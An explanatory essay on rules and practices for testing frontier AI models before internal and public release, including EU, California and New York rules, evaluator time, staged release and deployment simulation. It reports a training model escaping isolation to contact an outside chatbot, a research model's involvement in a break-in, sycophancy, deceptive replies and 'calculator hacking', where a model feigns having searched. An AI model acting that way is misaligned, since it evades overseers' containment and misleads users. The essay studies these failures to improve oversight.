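The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is the most detailed of the AI rules. A company can sign it to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused. A signatory must complete a full assessment of the most serious risks before putting a model on the European market, and may go ahead only if it judges those risks acceptable. It must also run lighter tests during development, at points it sets in advance.

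The company must give the EU's AI Office a report on the model by the time of release. If it is acting in good faith and supplies an interim version, it can deliver the full report up to 15 business days after the release.

California's SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. According to TensorFeed, a website on AI, it covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A developer must publish a report on a new or substantially modified model before or when releasing it. In it, large developers must also summarize their assessment of catastrophic risk and describe the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

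Large developers must also publish a safety framework that explains how they review their assessments when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. They must send the state a summary of their assessments of the risks from internal use, normally every three months, so the summary could arrive well after staff had started using a new model.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law. The legislature's original version would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the agreed amendments dropped the ban. The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, so it did not apply to any of the releases described here.

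| Rule | What must happen by release | Minimum time for testing | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Full risk assessment; at least an interim report to the AI Office | 20 business days, as guidance | In use since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Public report, including a summary of the risk assessment | None | In force |
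| New York's RAISE Act | Public report similar to California's | None | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |
| AEF-1 | – | 20 business days "often necessary" for very new systems | Voluntary |

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of independent testing organisations, published the AEF-1 standard in 2025. AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for outside evaluators' independence, access to models and freedom to report what they find.

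### What the rules would mean for a three-day test

The UK AI Security Institute had three working days to test Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. California's law would allow that. Anthropic would have to disclose that outsiders were involved, but neither California's law nor New York's sets a minimum number of days for testing.

The EU guidance is more demanding. The Code's appendix on evaluations, which miclchen quotes, calls at least 20 business days "appropriate for most systemic risks and model evaluation methods". A three-day test falls far short of that, but "most" allows exceptions, and a developer could argue that its own staff had worked on the same risk for much longer. Unless regulators apply the 20 days separately to each outside group, a three-day test can be part of an assessment that complies.

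AEF-1 would help an evaluator argue for more time, but its wording has a similar gap. It says 20 business days are often necessary for "substantially novel systems", but a developer could describe Opus 4.6 as an improved Opus 4.5.

The extra delay would have been modest. Twenty business days, counted from the Monday after Apollo Research first got access, would have ended on 20 February, 15 days after the actual release. Anthropic would then have needed a few more days to respond to the findings.

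### Who can say no

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* commits the company not to deploy a model whose remaining risks exceed acceptable levels, unless it adds safeguards that sufficiently reduce them. OpenAI decides what levels are acceptable. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, leaders could reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice, though a board committee oversaw their decisions. That committee is better placed than a product manager to resist pressure to launch on schedule, but it is still part of the company.

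Other developers' promises are often vaguer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic got the highest score, 34%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best framework on every criterion would have scored 54%, so unrealistic criteria don't fully explain the low scores. Most frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development, and it was unclear who had the final decision or a veto. The scores measure what companies had written down, and some may behave better than their documents require.

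Vague wording has legal advantages too. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. A company that promises outside evaluators 20 business days could be fined for giving them three, but probably not if it had promised only "adequate time." The law might therefore discourage the specific promises that would make it useful, unless the state or customers insist on them.

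The fines are also small next to the value of a launch. A developer with $500 million in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every 18 hours. The EU can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover (about 11 days' revenue), whichever is higher. It can also order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. This power could stop a release, but the AI Office may not have the full report until after the launch, so it would probably act as late as the US government did with Claude Fable 5.

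Making evaluators independent is easier than giving them a veto over a release. OpenAI says its protocols for the outside groups it began hosting in November cover conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods, disputes and publication. Such terms protect evaluators who report bad results, but they do not require the company to wait for those results before releasing a model.

### Before staff use the model

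A rule could also apply earlier, when the model leaves the research environment. OpenAI did this with its Astra models, which had to pass alignment tests before staff could use them. Such tests are blocking evaluations, meaning work cannot move to the next stage until the model passes.

In November OpenAI described a broader system that requires a model to pass one safety review before moving from research to internal deployment and another before external deployment. Each review covers the model and its safeguards. The fullest news account is *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞.

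During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolating and monitoring the model, because the company does not yet trust its behaviour. Once staff use the model in their ordinary work, it can reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code, which OpenAI calls a major change in risk. Before that step, OpenAI tests for particular failures, such as getting round security restrictions, and replays records of staff programming sessions to see what the new model would have done. It also checks whether the model can still be monitored, for example whether its written reasoning reveals an intention to cheat.

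A review before internal use is better timed than one in the week before a launch, because there are no customers to disappoint and the company may not have chosen a release date. Staff who want the new model for their own work may press for quick approval, but their requests commit the company less than a public promise would.

Even this review would have been too late for the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, which happened during a hacking test. The main model involved was a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model. According to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do.

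A rule that requires testing before release must also cover how to test safely. OpenAI now trains frontier models without an internet connection and monitors all research use of them. The monitoring it announced in August adds about 20% to the computing needed. On 20 September, a model in training found a flaw in the isolation and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitor detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the work. It has since built a central control that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds.

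### A fixed wait after registration

Anna Wang has proposed a rule that depends less on the developer's judgement. The developer would register a checkpoint with an auditor, then wait for a fixed period. Staff could not deploy the model internally until the waiting period ended.

The main advantage of a required wait is that the developer can't shorten it by starting late. If a company registers a checkpoint on 20 March and the wait is 20 business days, it can't use that version on 1 April, whatever it has promised. An outsider could also verify the dates, which is difficult with most releases now. The auditor could keep a digital fingerprint of the file to confirm that the company later used the same version.

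But developers produce many checkpoints. Suppose a company saves a promising new one every ten business days and must wait 20 before using it. Staff would always work with a version at least two steps behind the newest. Researchers would be tempted to call their use "testing", so the rule would need to define internal use clearly. It would also need to specify how much a company can change a checkpoint before the wait starts again. If every small repair restarted the wait, developers would have a reason to leave known faults unfixed.

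A fixed wait can also leave time unused, for example if the auditor has no staff free for the first two weeks or the model fails to run on the auditor's equipment. Work also often bunches up at the end of a fixed period, as the Food and Drug Administration's deadlines suggest. A better rule would start the wait when the auditor first has usable access and pause it while a technical fault prevents testing. It could also let the auditor end the wait early for a model that differs little from one already assessed.

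### Early versions and impatient rivals

Early checkpoints may differ from the released model, but evaluators who wait for the final version start late. As a reasonable compromise, evaluators can run the slow tests early and do a short check on the final version. The UK institute did something like this with Opus 4.6 when it confirmed that its findings appeared representative of the released model. A rule could require this check before release, and more testing if the results differed by more than an agreed amount.

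Retesting also matters after release. Under OpenAI's governance framework, an update to a model or a reason to think its risk has changed may trigger lighter tests. Every six months, the company also decides whether to update the formal report on its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary if a more capable model is due within a month, which is sensible if the replacement arrives on time and the old model is then withdrawn.

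These triggers would have done little about the sycophantic GPT-4o update of 2025, though. The framework defines its risks as severe harms, such as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. Flattery that harms people one at a time falls below that level, so a developer needs separate triggers for ordinary updates.

Competition is a more basic objection. A company that waits 20 business days may lose customers to one that doesn't. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI argued in December that a developer holding back alone can lose ground. It called for shared rules requiring developers to show that their safeguards work before passing agreed limits, but left open the exact threshold and how to pass the check.

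If every company has to wait equally long, none falls behind the others by waiting. *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal, applies the same idea to failed tests. When one developer's model fails a set of dangerous-capability tests, the other developers are told and pause related work too, resuming only when they meet certain safety conditions. They could do so voluntarily, by agreement, through a shared auditor or because the law requires it. A developer would then no longer lose the market to a rival because its model failed a test. But companies would have to report their own failures, and a developer that was already behind might welcome a pause for competitive reasons rather than safety.

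These rules don't bind a foreign developer that stays outside the arrangement, which is a good argument against very long waits but a weak one against a few more weeks. OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra by 27 days and still described it as ahead of its competitors at launch.

### Failures that appear only in use

Some failures appear only when people use a model for real work, as OpenAI found with its long-running model. The company therefore argues for iterative deployment, which means releasing a model gradually, watching it and being ready to pause.

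This supports adding stages, but it doesn't justify skipping the assessment before each one. Limited use provides evidence, and a company has to wait long enough to read it before moving on. A forum post, *Proposal: The Glasswing Standard*, suggests building a general release process on Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gave a Mythos model to selected defenders first. A rule for staged release could set a minimum gap between stages, longer than the few days planned for GPT-6 Astra, and specify which findings would stop the next stage.

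Staged release gives outsiders less chance to notice problems if development continues at full speed. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* warns against delaying public release without also delaying development and internal deployment. Such a delay would widen the gap between what a company can use and what everyone else can see. This makes a review before internal deployment more attractive than a longer wait just before launch, because it delays the company's own use of the model as well as the public's.

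### Simulating a release

Developers can learn something about ordinary use without releasing the model. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that OpenAI now lists among its regular measures in *How we measure alignment* (2026).

The researchers take real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, remove identifying details and cut each one off after a user's message. The new model writes the next reply. An automated audit looks for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, and AI graders count the familiar kinds. If 20 replies in 100,000 are deceptive, the researchers predict the same rate after release. Once the model is public, they repeat the count on real conversations and compare the two rates.

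A test of the simulation on GPT-5-series models used about 1.3 million conversations and covered 20 types of misbehaviour. For types whose real rate changed by at least half between models, the simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 84% of cases. Where it could be compared with OpenAI's usual tests, the simulation was right 92% of the time and the usual tests 54%, barely better than chance. The usual tests use prompts that had caused trouble before.

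Those figures are less useful for a release decision than they look, because nobody knows beforehand which rates will change that much. Across all 20 types combined, the simulation's forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming no change from the previous model. The simulation did best when the new model behaved differently from the previous one, which is also when a developer most needs a warning.

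The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, which engineers may be able to fix. The behavior first appeared in GPT-5.1, and a later audit of simulated conversations did find it, so OpenAI could have caught it before that release with this method.

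The simulation also makes it harder for a model to recognise a test. When asked to tell tests from real conversations, GPT-5.2 labelled at least 98.9% of traditional tests as tests, but only about 5% of real conversations and a similar share of simulated ones.

Models that act on computers are harder to simulate, because running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. The researchers had another AI model invent the responses that files and programs would have given. When that model had the original records and a copy of the code, an AI judge picked its imitation as the real thing 49.5% of the time, compared with the 50% expected for a perfect imitation.

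Simulation can easily miss rare disasters. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. A developer would need to simulate about 30 million to have a 95% chance of seeing it once. Developers can also learn little from old conversations about what people will do with an entirely new ability, so the method can't replace expert attacks or tests for weapons knowledge.

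Outsiders can use a weaker version of this method. With a public collection of older chats, the researchers correctly predicted which of two models would behave better 64% of the time. Their rate estimates were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 when they used OpenAI's recent private data. An auditor with supervised access to the private data could presumably predict as well as the company.

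A regulator could ask developers to register such forecasts with an auditor before they announce a launch date, and to publish the actual rates a month after release. A company whose forecasts were repeatedly too optimistic would have to allow a larger safety margin next time.
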